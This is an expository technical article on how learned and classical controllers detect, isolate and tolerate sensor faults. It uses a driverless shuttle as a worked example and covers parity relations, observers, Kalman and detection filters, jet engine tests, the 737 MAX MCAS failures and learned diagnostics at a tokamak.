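# Graceful degradation of learned controllers when monitoring signals are lost

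## Controllers, signals and graceful degradation

A machine degrades gracefully if it is designed to keep its most important functions, above all safety, and give up performance in planned steps as faults accumulate. Much of the early work on this concerned aircraft. Jiang (2005), in *Fault-tolerant Control Systems*, credits two accidents in the late 1970s with speeding up this work. In one, in April 1977, an elevator (the hinged surface that pitches an aircraft's nose up or down) jammed at 19 degrees on a Delta L-1011. The pilot did not know about the jam but drew on experience to land safely with the controls that still worked.

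A learned controller uses a policy in place of a pilot's experience or an engineer's equations. The policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps observations to actions. Training mostly takes place in a simulator or a well-instrumented laboratory, where many signals are available. After training, some of those signals fail, some are wrong, and some are missing because they existed only in training. Designers need to decide what the controller should do in these cases and how to check beforehand that it will do it.

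### The feedback loop

Engineers call the physical system under control, such as an aircraft, a boiler or a robot arm, the plant. Sensors measure the plant. A controller compares the measurements with the desired behaviour and computes a correction, which actuators (motors, valves, brakes) apply. The sensors then measure the plant again, and the loop repeats. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) gives the example of a household thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a set point and turns the heating on or off. Heat takes time to reach the room, so a good thermostat turns the heating off a little before the room reaches the set point.

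The correction is only as good as the measurement. Suppose the thermostat's sensor reads three degrees low and the set point is 20. The controller heats the room to 23, where the sensor reads 20, and the controller has no data showing the error. If the sensor instead sticks at 17, the heating keeps running because the reading never reaches the set point. A wrong reading leads to a wrong action, which changes the plant, and the next reading comes from the changed plant. Åström and Murray warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning is tricky in such a loop because the controller and the plant influence each other.

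FBSwiki's *System Modeling*, part of the textbook's companion site, defines the state of a plant as a set of variables that summarises the plant's past in order to predict its future. The state of the planets, for example, consists of their present positions and velocities, so predicting their motion doesn't require a record of earlier orbits. Sensors usually measure only part of the state, and with some error.

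### A shuttle on a straight track

A driverless shuttle running along a straight track at 10 m/s will serve as the running example. Its controller acts once every 0.1 s, and k counts the steps. The state has two parts, the position p(k) in metres and the speed v(k) in metres per second. The controller's output is an acceleration command u(k), in metres per second squared. The model of the plant is

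p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 u(k)

With no command, the shuttle moves forward 1 m per step at constant speed. A command of −2 reduces its speed by 0.2 m/s per step. The first equation omits the distance that acceleration adds within a step, which is 1 cm at 2 m/s².

The shuttle has a position sensor, which gives p(k) with a noise standard deviation of 0.3 m, and a wheel-speed sensor, which gives v(k) with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. Most position readings therefore fall within 0.3 m of the true position, and the missing centimetre is small compared with that noise. The two sensors also provide overlapping information, since a changing position implies a speed. Control engineers use this overlap mainly through parity relations, which combine measurements into a quantity that should be zero, and observers, which run a model of the plant alongside the real one.

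### Policies that come from training

An engineer could write the shuttle's controller by hand, such as a rule that accelerates in proportion to how far the speed is below 10 m/s. Reinforcement learning instead finds a controller by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same loop in different terms. An agent sends an action to its environment, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses the observation to update an internal state, from which its policy picks the next action. A reward function scores each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. For the shuttle, the reward might deduct points for straying from 10 m/s and for harsh braking. An ordinary policy does not take the reward as an input, so it can run without one after training.

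The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write as

MDP = ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩

Here S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and R gives the reward. The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as a reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a policy that observes the full state needs no memory.

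Most real machines do not have the full state. The partially observable version (POMDP) adds two items:

POMDP = ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩

Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each observation in each state. The policy receives the observation but not the state.

Strictly speaking, the shuttle's control problem is a POMDP even when both sensors work, because their readings are noisy, although together they come close to the state. Losing the wheel-speed sensor changes only Ω and O; the track, the physics and the goal stay the same. Speed then has to be inferred from a series of position fixes, since a single fix gives no information about it. This is why policies for partially observable problems usually have a memory, commonly a recurrent network that updates a running summary of the past with each new observation.

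That memory may not need to be sophisticated. Wang and colleagues left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. The agents recalled information over hundreds of steps and performed about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks, with 47 to 70% fewer trainable parameters. This is mildly encouraging for a controller that has lost a sensor, because some of the missing information is in the recent history and a crude memory can hold it. A policy with no memory cannot use that history, however well it is trained. But the agents had all of training to adapt to what they could not observe, which is easier than losing a sensor partway through a run.

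### Faults, losses and corrupted readings

A fault is a defect in a component; a failure is the system no longer doing its job. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, makes roughly the same distinction, and Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, build on it. Which word applies depends on where one draws the boundary. A dead wheel-speed sensor has failed as a sensor, but for the shuttle as a whole it is a fault, and the business of fault-tolerant control is to keep it from becoming anything worse. (Jiang, like many engineers, uses "failure" for both.)

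Faults also differ from the disturbances that every controller must handle, such as a headwind or a full load of passengers. According to *A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* (2020), filtering or a robust design can deal with disturbances, but a fault is too severe a change for a fixed controller to absorb, so it must be detected and its effect removed. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the same survey covers "passive" fault-tolerant control, in which a fixed controller copes with faults that its designer specified in advance.

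Sensors can fail in two ways that need quite different responses. Signal loss means that no reading arrives, which leaves a visible gap, while signal corruption means that a reading arrives but is wrong, though it may look normal. Their causes overlap, and the survey's list includes vibration, bad connections, magnetic interference, a drop in supply voltage, an overloaded network and an intruder who injects false data. The table gives four common corruptions of the shuttle's wheel-speed sensor, where n(k) is the sensor's ordinary noise.

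| Corruption | Reading at step k | Consequence for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The value from some earlier step, repeated | Nearly right until the speed changes |
| Biased | v(k) + b + n(k), with b constant | Wrong by the same amount at every speed |
| Drifting | v(k) + b(k) + n(k), with b(k) growing slowly | Right at first, and no single step looks odd |
| Delayed | v(k−d) + n(k−d), a reading d steps old | Right at steady speed, out of date during braking |

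While the shuttle cruises at 10 m/s, the frozen sensor and the delayed one do little harm. Their readings become wrong when it brakes, which is when an accurate speed matters most. The survey also divides faults by timing into abrupt, slowly developing and intermittent ones (such as a loose wire), and rates none of them as easy to detect.

A visible signal loss should be less harmful than a corrupted signal because the controller can switch to another plan. This advantage is less reliable with neural networks, which typically need a number for every input, so someone has to choose a value for the missing one. If the software fills it with zero, the loss becomes a corruption, and the policy receives a speed of 0 while the shuttle is moving at 10 m/s.

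### Degradation, robustness and the "fail" words

Robustness is the ability of a single, unchanged controller to maintain its performance despite disturbances and modelling errors of limited size. The centrifugal governor on Watt's steam engine was robust to changes in load. When the load lightened and the engine sped up, a pair of spinning balls swung outward and closed the throttle, which slowed the engine. No part had broken, and the governor did not need to change how it worked.

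Stolte and colleagues give the clearest definitions of a system's condition after faults occur. For a combination of faults f, they set o(f) = 1 if the system is still in a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk, and still provides its specified function. They set o(f) = 0 if it is safe but no longer provides the function, and o(f) = −1 otherwise. When o(f) = 1, they also compare the performance still available with the nominal performance, the level that people expect of the system when it has no faults.

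A fail-operational system has o(f) = 1 and loses no required performance. For example, if one motor fails in a two-motor electronic steering system and the other can supply all the required torque, the car steers as before. A fail-safe system has o(f) = 0. It gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition, like an automated car that pulls over. A fail-degraded system is between the two, because it still provides its function (o(f) = 1) but below nominal performance. An example is the "limp home" mode of a combustion engine, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

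In these terms, graceful degradation means that performance falls in steps as faults add up, while o(f) stays at 1 for as long as that is safe and then drops to 0, never reaching −1. The shuttle might hold 10 m/s with both sensors working, continue more slowly with one, and stop when it has neither. Designers accept this loss of performance mostly for economic reasons. They cannot back up everything because spare parts cost money and add weight. Jiang proposes lowering the demands on the system after a fault and maintaining only its most essential part. The actuators that still work should normally bring the plant to a safe state, and completing the mission comes second.

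Not everyone uses these terms as defined above. Stolte and colleagues found that some authors call a system fail-operational when it provides only a minimal level of service, which Stolte and colleagues would call fail-degraded. They also insist that each label applies to a particular combination of faults at a particular level of the system. In the steering example, motor A is fail-safe because it goes limp, while the steering as a whole is fail-operational. To put one label on an entire system, an engineer would have to know every combination of faults that can occur, and Stolte and colleagues call this "challenging to say the least". A system with only 20 possible faults has more than a million combinations.

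### Three groups of signals

The signals that a learned controller can lose fall into three groups, according to what they do for it.

Operational sensor inputs are the readings the policy acts on, such as the shuttle's position fix and wheel speed. If one is lost, the policy has to act on partial or false information about the plant. The loss is unplanned and happens while the shuttle is already moving.

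Privileged inputs are available only in training. A simulator provides the shuttle's exact position and speed and the exact friction of the rails, and a designer can use these values to speed up learning. The designer knows in advance that they will be unavailable once the shuttle runs on the real track, so the problem is to train a policy that will not need them there.

Rewards and safety filters evaluate or correct behaviour. A safety filter blocks or alters actions it classifies as unsafe. On the shuttle, it might override any command to accelerate near an occupied platform. If either signal is lost, the policy still has its information about the plant, but it loses the feedback or restraint that kept its behaviour acceptable. Losing a filter is a clear risk because a policy trained with one may never have learned to avoid the actions it blocked.

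Researchers formally model missing rewards with the monitored Markov decision process, in which the agent sometimes receives a symbol for "unobservable" in place of a reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out the rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer observes any reward, but its task is unchanged because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that a monitored process can hide the reward, whereas a POMDP hides part of the state.

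Classical fault-tolerant control offers little help when rewards or privileged inputs are lost. The 2020 survey sorts faults by location into sensor, actuator and plant faults, and an absent supervisor fits none of these categories. Jiang is not very worried about sensor faults because sensors do not act on the plant and engineers can often install several and cross-check them. An extra sensor cannot replace the supervisor or supply the simulator's exact friction value. Engineers can, however, cross-check the shuttle's position fix and wheel speed without duplicating either sensor.

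## Checking one sensor against others

The simplest way to check a sensor is to compare it with another of the same kind. If two wheel-speed sensors on the shuttle read 10 and 11 m/s, at least one of them is wrong, and with three sensors the controller can use the two that agree. Engineers call the duplication hardware redundancy and the comparison voting. Merrill's NASA survey, *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines* (1988), reports that duplication exposes small errors as well as large ones, since any detectable gap between two like sensors indicates a fault. But each duplicate adds weight and cost and can itself fail, and Merrill counts sensors among the least reliable parts of an engine's control system.

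A simpler test uses a sensor's own recent readings, which Merrill calls temporal redundancy. A range check rejects values that the plant can't reach, such as a shuttle speed of 60 m/s. A rate check rejects changes that are too fast, such as a drop from 10 to 4 m/s in one step, which would need a deceleration of 60 m/s². Both checks are reliable, but they only catch gross errors. They miss slow drifts and modest offsets present when the sensor was switched on.

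Analytical redundancy uses known relations among different measurements, such as the shuttle's position and wheel speed, to check or replace one of them. In practice, engineers combine it with duplicate sensors. The PW2037, which Merrill describes as the first operational jet engine to use analytical redundancy, has two sensors and a computed estimate for each measurement. A difference between the two sensors' readings reveals a fault, and the estimate then determines which sensor to keep. The F-8 digital fly-by-wire aircraft used the same arrangement.

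### Deriving a parity relation

A parity relation, which should equal zero when nothing is faulty, can include commands as well as measurements. For the shuttle one can be guessed, but there is a general recipe for any plant with a linear model:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here x is the state, u the command and y the list of sensor readings, while A, B and C are matrices of known numbers. The recipe starts by collecting the readings over a short window and writing each one in terms of the state at the start of the window. The readings at step k are C x(k). Those at step k+1 are CA x(k) + CB u(k), those at step k+2 are CA² x(k) + CAB u(k) + CB u(k+1), and so on. Stacked in one column, they become

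Y = O x(k) + H U

Y contains every reading in the window, and U contains every command. O is the stack of C, CA, CA² and so on, and H contains the numbers that multiply the commands.

Nobody knows the state exactly, so the next step removes it. This takes a list of weights w, not all zero, for which w′O = 0 (w′ is w written as a row). Multiplying the stacked equation by w′ then gives

r = w′(Y − H U) = 0

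If the readings also contain noise N and a sensor error F, the same calculation gives r = w′N + w′F. The true position and speed cancel, so r depends only on the noise and the error. This r is a residual, the difference between what the sensors measured and what the model predicts.

Suitable weights exist whenever the window contains more readings than the state has variables, and each surplus reading supplies at least one independent relation. Over two steps the shuttle has four readings and two state variables. Write yₚ for the position reading and yᵥ for the wheel-speed reading. For the readings yₚ(k), yᵥ(k), yₚ(k+1) and yᵥ(k+1), the rows of O are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1). The weights −1, −0.1, 1 and 0 cancel both columns, which gives

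r(k) = yₚ(k+1) − yₚ(k) − 0.1 yᵥ(k)

This is the distance covered in a step minus the distance that the wheel speed implies. The command is absent because it only affects the position one step later.

*Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis* (Nyberg, 1997) traces parity relations to Potter and Suman, who defined them in 1977 during intense work on aircraft control and navigation. Their relations compared readings taken at the same instant. For example, four accelerometers in three dimensions give four readings for three unknowns, and therefore one relation. Such relations don't help on the shuttle, because its position at one instant implies nothing about its speed. Chow's MIT thesis, *A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980), extended the relations to windows of time, and *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure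 detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) brought this extension to a wider readership. Chow also proved that, given a long enough window, every sensor has a relation that involves only its own readings and the commands.

### A speed bias on the shuttle

Suppose the wheel-speed sensor develops a bias of 1 m/s, which shifts the residual by 0.1 m per step. The position sensor has noise of 0.3 m, so the difference between two readings has noise of √2 × 0.3 = 0.42 m. The shift from a single step is too small to distinguish from this noise.

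The remedy is a longer window. Adding up the residuals of 20 steps, or 2 s, gives

r₂₀(k) = yₚ(k+20) − yₚ(k) − 0.1 [yᵥ(k) + … + yᵥ(k+19)]

The position readings in the middle cancel, so the position noise is still 0.42 m. The 20 wheel-speed readings add only about 0.04 m. The bias has grown to 2 m, which is about 4.7 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, a healthy shuttle would produce a gap that large less than once in 300,000 checks.

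The longer window delays detection, and the shuttle travels about 20 m before the bias stands out. A still longer window would expose smaller biases, but it would also let errors in the model build up. The shuttle's model omits a centimetre per step during braking, which adds up to 0.2 m over 20 steps. A wheel worn by 1% makes the measured speed 0.1 m/s too high. This is harmless in itself, but over 20 s it shifts the residual by 2 m, as much as the serious bias did over 2 s.

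### Which sensor is wrong

A residual of −2 m shows that the two sensors disagree, but not which one is at fault. A wheel-speed sensor that reads 1 m/s too high can produce this residual, and so can a position sensor whose reading slips backwards by 1 m every second. No amount of data from this relation can separate the two explanations, because both produce the same residual at every step.

Isolation, which means working out which component is faulty, needs relations that leave something out. The shuttle's commands provide them. One relation links the wheel speed to the command and ignores the position sensor:

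yᵥ(k+1) − yᵥ(k) − 0.1 u(k) = 0

Another links the position to the command and ignores the wheel-speed sensor:

yₚ(k+2) − 2yₚ(k+1) + yₚ(k) − 0.01 u(k) = 0

Each possible fault now breaks a different pair of relations.

| Relation | Wheel-speed sensor faulty | Position sensor faulty | Motor or brakes faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | Broken | Broken | Holds |
| Speed and command | Broken | Holds | Broken |
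| Position and command | Holds | Broken | Broken |

Chow works through a system of the same form and calls this generalized voting. The method clears every component in a relation that holds and identifies the component common to all the broken relations as the faulty one. It works only if each component appears in at least one relation and is absent from at least one other, and only one fault occurs at a time.

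The table simplifies the real signals. When the 1 m/s bias appears, the relation between speed and command jumps by 1 m/s against noise of only 0.14 m/s, so it breaks immediately and clearly. One step later both speed readings contain the bias, so it cancels and the relation holds again. The relation between position and speed takes 2 s to break. The two alarms therefore never coincide, and the voting logic has to store the earlier one. Chow warns about a milder version of this problem, in which one relation responds a step later than another and deciding too early identifies the wrong component. The relation between position and command is even weaker. It could confirm very little over such a short window, because braking at 2 m/s² contributes only 2 cm against noise of 0.73 m.

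Some faults do not show up in any parity relation. A position sensor that reads 5 m too far forward at every step gives the same readings as a healthy sensor on a shuttle 5 m further along. Algebraically, a constant position offset is a multiple of the first column of O, which w was chosen to cancel. Nyberg distinguishes "strongly detectable" faults, which a residual can register permanently, from those that may show only briefly, and treats this as a property of the system. A better formula for r will therefore not help. The shuttle needs an outside reference, such as a beacon at a known point on the track.

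### Relations that tolerate model error

The relation between speed and command also depends on how closely the shuttle follows its commands. Chow describes how to stop a bias from cancelling itself by predicting the speed from one early reading and then only from what drives it. On the shuttle, that means adding up the commands given after that reading. The bias then stays visible, but errors from anything the model leaves out also build up. On a 1% uphill gradient, gravity slows the shuttle by about 0.1 m/s², so after 10 s the prediction is wrong by 1 m/s even though nothing is faulty.

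The relation between position and speed does not have this problem, because distance is speed multiplied by time on any gradient and with any load. Chow draws the same lesson from earlier work on aircraft sensors. An aircraft's velocity and acceleration are related through aerodynamics, which engineers know only roughly from experiments, and also by definition, because acceleration is the rate of change of velocity. Checks based on the definition still work when the aerodynamic model is wrong.

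Chow and Willsky turned this preference into an optimisation. Let η stand for the uncertain numbers in the model, such as a friction coefficient known only to lie within some range. No choice of weights makes r exactly zero for every η, so they look for the weights that do best in the worst case:

minimise over w the maximum over η of E[r²], with the length of w fixed at 1

E[r²] is the average squared residual of a healthy plant. Fixing the length of the weight vector rules out the useless answer in which every weight is zero. The designer solves this problem for each candidate relation, then prefers the relations in which a fault produces a large residual compared with the largest residual from a healthy plant.

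Even before the journal version appeared, Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, described the design problem as complex and nonlinear, with a solution that changes with the operating point and has to be found again for every further relation. They proposed a geometric alternative. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on different scales, so that y₂ = αy₁. Plotted against each other, healthy readings lie on a line, and the parity relation measures the distance from it. If α is uncertain, the possible lines form a wedge, and the best relation measures along the direction most nearly perpendicular to everything in the wedge. A variant needs only one singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, and ranks all the relations from most to least robust.

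This seems the more practical of the two, though both require the engineer to state how wrong the model might be. Lou and colleagues also explain that robustness is harder to achieve in fault detection than in ordinary control, because a controller is designed to keep error signals small, while a fault detector has to amplify them and so amplifies the effects of a poor model too.

### The 737 MAX

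Extra sensors help reveal a fault only if the controller compares their readings. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. But its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one of them. MCAS could automatically push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer at the tail. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

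The US regulator's review, FAA (2020), found that erroneous data from a single sensor had activated MCAS. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, lists reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated, and nobody noticed. A miscalibrated sensor has a bias but can still pass range and rate checks indefinitely.

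Feedback then made the error much worse. The FAA describes how, as long as the reading stayed too high, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its position at the time, until the crew could no longer compensate with the elevator. The thermostat with the stuck sensor behaves in the same way. A warning that the two sensors disagreed existed in the software, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional display. (The FAA wrote before the Ethiopian investigation had finished, so its account of the second crash relies on preliminary and interim findings.)

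The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and disregards them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. It also issues only one nose-down command per event, and stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can stop acting without identifying the faulty one. The same approach works for any function that the plant can safely do without.

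If the function had to continue, an engineer would need a third relation. One is that in level-winged flight through still air, the angle of attack equals the aircraft's pitch angle minus its flight path angle. Gusts would make this relation less accurate, and the engineer would have to allow for them in the same way as for the shuttle's gradient.

### Running a jet engine on estimates

An engine controller must keep acting when a sensor fails in flight, so it needs a value for the missing measurement. Analytical redundancy can supply one. Merrill credits Wallhagen and Arpasi with first using the method on engine sensors, in 1974. They ran a J85 turbojet on a ground test stand with two sensors, one for rotor speed and one for compressor outlet pressure. A computer checked how fast each reading changed and declared a fault after several impossible rates in a row. It then replaced the lost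 reading with an estimate looked up in a table from the remaining engine variables, and the whole cycle took 15 ms.

| Condition | Steady rotor speed | Thrust |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor replaced by an estimate | Within 1% of its final value | 92% of maximum |
| Both sensors replaced by estimates | About 99% of the value without faults | 87% of maximum |

The engineers also had to make the engine accelerate more slowly, taking 30 s instead of the usual 3 s to go from idle to full power, at least when both sensors were out. This was probably because the tables didn't model how the engine changes over time, so a fast acceleration would have taken it away from the conditions the tables described.

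The engine degraded gracefully. It kept running at nearly the right speed, but it lost 8% of its thrust with the first fault and another 5 percentage points with the second, and it became slow to respond. A tenfold increase in acceleration time would hardly matter in cruise, but a pilot who abandons a landing close to the ground needs full power within seconds. The test covered only sudden, large faults on a stationary engine at sea level, so it provides little evidence about gradual sensor drift or engines in flight.

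A companion study by Hrach and colleagues, which Merrill also reports, used a simulated TF30 turbofan with four sensors over a wider operating range. The engine maintained about the same thrust with up to three of the sensors replaced by estimates. With the afterburner lit, however, control was acceptable with no more than one sensor fault, and then only if acceleration was severely limited.

### Relations learned from data

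The J85's computer filled in its own tables while the engine ran, an early example of learning a relation from data. Modern versions use a neural network instead of a table. They appeal to engineers who are confident that two measurements are related but can't write down how.

Fusion research has many such cases. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and scientists monitor the plasma with instruments called diagnostics. One of these, Thomson scattering, measures the temperature and density of the plasma's electrons from the laser light they scatter. It is accurate but takes only about 200 measurements a second, too few to follow the bursts of energy at the plasma's edge, which end within a millisecond. Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Super-Resolution*, trained a network called Diag2Diag to infer the Thomson readings from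 five other diagnostics, some of which take more than a million samples a second.

The researchers drew 135,233 training samples from 4,000 plasma discharges recorded at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego between 2017 and 2022. The network used the Thomson readings only as training targets, not as inputs. Its estimates accounted for about 92% of the variation in the real readings (R² = 0.92), and it could produce them at 1 MHz, compared with 0.2 kHz for the Thomson readings. To check the estimates between Thomson readings, the researchers overlaid the readings from more than 20 nearly identical bursts in one discharge to form one complete cycle. The network's output for a single burst closely followed that composite.

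This result is good evidence that the network could replace a lost Thomson system, because the network runs without the instrument and would give the same estimates on a day when the laser failed. The network is less sensitive as a check on the instrument than the R² suggests. The unexplained 8% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of √0.08, or 28% of the readings' standard deviation, and a fault has to exceed that to stand out in a single sample.

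The larger claims for the method go further than the experiments. *Machine Learning-Based Multimodal Super-Resolution*, a conference summary by Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues, presents it as an answer to single-diagnostic failures, and the US Department of Energy's *Filling in the Gaps* (2026) describes it as a fail-safe that reduces the need for redundancy. But an estimate can't check an instrument it has replaced. If a power plant's designers leave out the Thomson system because Diag2Diag can infer its readings, no measurement remains to expose a wrong inference.

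A learned relation can also fail when its inputs fail, and Jalalvand and colleagues did not test for this. They selected discharges in which all the key diagnostics had recorded data, so the network had no examples of a missing one. More than half of its 236 inputs come from a single diagnostic, which measures microwaves emitted by the electrons, and a fault there could distort every estimate at once. A frozen input would be especially hard to detect because two of the diagnostics are slow, and the software repeats their last reading until a new one arrives. For up to 5 ms, the network therefore receives the same input from a failed instrument as from a working one between samples.

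A learned relation may stop holding even when its inputs are perfect. Distance equals speed multiplied by time on every track, but a correlation found in six years of discharges may partly reflect how the operators ran the machine in those years. A new kind of plasma could break the correlation without any fault. The residual would then grow, and an operator could not easily tell whether the sensor had failed or the relation had stopped holding. If the estimate had already replaced the sensor, the operator would have no residual to check.

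Chow's voting rule suggests a partial remedy in which several estimators are trained and each diagnostic is left out of at least one. A 1975 simulation study by Ellis, described in Merrill's survey, did something similar for a turbofan with five measurements. Each of the ten possible pairs of measurements produced an estimate of every variable, and the controller used a weighted average that excluded estimates too far from the rest. A single bad sensor affects only four of the ten pairs. The scheme does not protect against a fault that affects all the sensors at once, such as a drop in their shared supply voltage.

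## Detecting and locating faults with observers

An observer runs a model of the plant with the same commands the plant receives, and uses each new measurement to correct the model's estimate of the state a little. The estimate therefore carries forward information from earlier readings, whereas a parity relation uses only the readings in a short window.

### The observer equation

For the linear plant of the previous section, the observer is

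r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

Here x̂ is the estimated state and r is the residual. The first two terms of the second line are the model's prediction. The designer chooses the numbers in the gain L, which determine how far each residual moves the estimate. Without L, the observer would be a plain simulation, and its starting errors would never die out on the shuttle and would grow on an unstable plant.

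Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k)

The command cancels out of the error because the plant and the model both receive it. The eigenvalues of A − LC are the factors by which the basic patterns in the error shrink or grow at each step, so the error dies out if they are all smaller than 1 in magnitude. If the sensor readings over time are enough to determine the whole state, the designer can choose L to place the eigenvalues anywhere.

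Suppose the shuttle's observer uses only the position sensor, with L = (0.4, 0.4). The rows of A − LC are then (0.6, 0.1) and (−0.4, 1), and both eigenvalues are 0.8. After 3 s, less than 1% of an initial position error remains. The observer also estimates the speed from the position readings. If the shuttle is repeatedly ahead of its predicted position, the estimated speed rises.

The correction also limits the error caused by a poor model. On the 1% uphill gradient, the error of a speed prediction made from commands alone keeps growing, while the observer's estimate settles at 0.1 m/s above the true speed.

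A Kalman filter has the same structure but calculates the gain from noise statistics. The designer supplies R, the variance of the measurement noise, and Q, the variance of the random disturbances that push the state away from the model. The filter keeps track of P, the variance of its own prediction error, and sets

L = A P C′ (C P C′ + R)⁻¹

P(k+1) = A P A′ + Q − L (C P C′ + R) L′

With several sensors or state variables, these variances become covariance matrices. When the prediction is uncertain compared with the sensor, P is large and the measurement gets more weight. If the shuttle's unmodelled accelerations have a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the gain settles at about (0.26, 0.29). If the standard deviation is only 0.1 m/s², the gain settles at about (0.08, 0.03). The smaller gain gives a smoother estimate, but on the 1% gradient the speed error grows to about 0.25 m/s.

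The Kalman gain gives the smallest average squared error if the noise matches the stated statistics, but it is not designed to make faults visible. In *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, Beard (1971) distinguishes a state estimator, which should suppress all errors, from a fault-detection filter, which should make certain errors large and easy to recognise.

### Faults that fade from the residual

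Suppose the shuttle's position sensor suddenly starts reading b metres too far forward and continues to do so. With L = (0.4, 0.4), the residual at successive steps is 1, 0.6, 0.32, 0.128, 0 and −0.08 times b. The general formula is

r(k) = b (1 − k/4) 0.8ᵏ

The residual dips to about −0.17b before fading to zero. An observer whose starting position is wrong by b produces exactly the same sequence of residuals. In both cases, the correction moves the estimate until it agrees with the sensor. The table shows the results when b is 5 m.

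| Time after the fault | Residual | Error in estimated position | Error in estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.0 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 1.6 m | 3.4 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.6 m | 4.4 m | 3.8 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 0 m | 5.0 m | 4.1 m/s |
| 1.0 s | −0.8 m | 5.8 m | 2.7 m/s |
| 3.0 s | 0.0 m | 5.0 m | 0.1 m/s |

The residual's normal noise is about 0.34 m, so 1 m is a sensible alarm threshold. The alarm sounds for three readings and then stops, although the position estimate is still off by 5 m. Meanwhile, the estimated speed rises to 14 m/s, and a controller that relied on it would brake hard unnecessarily.

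Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, gives this behaviour a precise definition. A fault is detectable in a residual if the transfer function from the fault to the residual is not zero, which means that the fault has some effect at some time. It is strongly detectable if a constant fault also has a lasting effect. Nyberg calls a fault weakly detectable if it meets the first condition but not the second. For the shuttle's position sensor the transfer function is

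G(z) = (z − 1)² / (z − 0.8)²

where z stands for a shift of one step. Setting z = 1 gives the long-term response to a constant fault, and here it is zero. Because the factor (z − 1) appears twice, even a steady drift fades. If the position reading slips forward by 1 m every second, the residual peaks at 0.2 m, which is less than the noise, and returns to zero. The observer's speed estimate is by then 1 m/s too high.

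Chen found the same effect in a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart keeps upright. Chen applied the same fault signal to each of three sensors in turn. For two of them, the residual followed the shape of the fault, but for the sensor that measures the cart's position, the residual responded only when the fault changed. Chen attributed this to the design of the residual generator and suggested passing the residual through the slow filter 1/(s + 0.01). The filter's output decays over about 100 s, so the filter prolongs the alarm but does not make it permanent.

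Nyberg later proved that no linear residual generator can strongly detect that fault, for the same reason that none can permanently register the shuttle's constant position offset. A monitor for such a fault must store the alarm when it occurs, because later readings look normal and a computer restart would erase the only evidence.

### Finding the faulty component

Beard's MIT thesis introduced the detection filter, an observer whose gain makes different faults push the residual in different directions. The idea is easiest to see when the sensors measure the whole state, as the shuttle's do when it uses both. Choosing L with rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0, 0.2) gives

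e(k+1) = 0.8 e(k)

The position and speed errors now shrink separately, so an error in one no longer causes an error in the other. The residual has a position component in metres and a speed component in metres per second.

| Fault | Residual when it first appears | Residual after it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Motor or brakes produce an extra acceleration a | (0, 0.1a) | (0, 0.5a) |
| Position sensor reads b too high | (b, 0) | (0, 0) |
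| Wheel-speed sensor reads c too high | (0, c) | (−0.5c, 0) |

A motor fault always moves the residual along the speed axis, and a position fault always moves it along the position axis. A wheel-speed bias moves the residual along the speed axis at first, so it looks like a motor fault, but the residual ends up on the position axis. Identifying the bias therefore requires following the residual for about a second.

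Beard proved more generally that when the sensors measure the whole state, an actuator fault produces a residual in one fixed direction, whatever its size or timing, while a sensor fault produces one that moves within a plane. The shuttle has only two sensors, so the plane contains every possible residual. With ten sensors, residuals can span more dimensions, but faults in two sensors may still share a plane, and then direction alone can't tell them apart. If the sensors measure only part of the state, the designer may need more than one filter.

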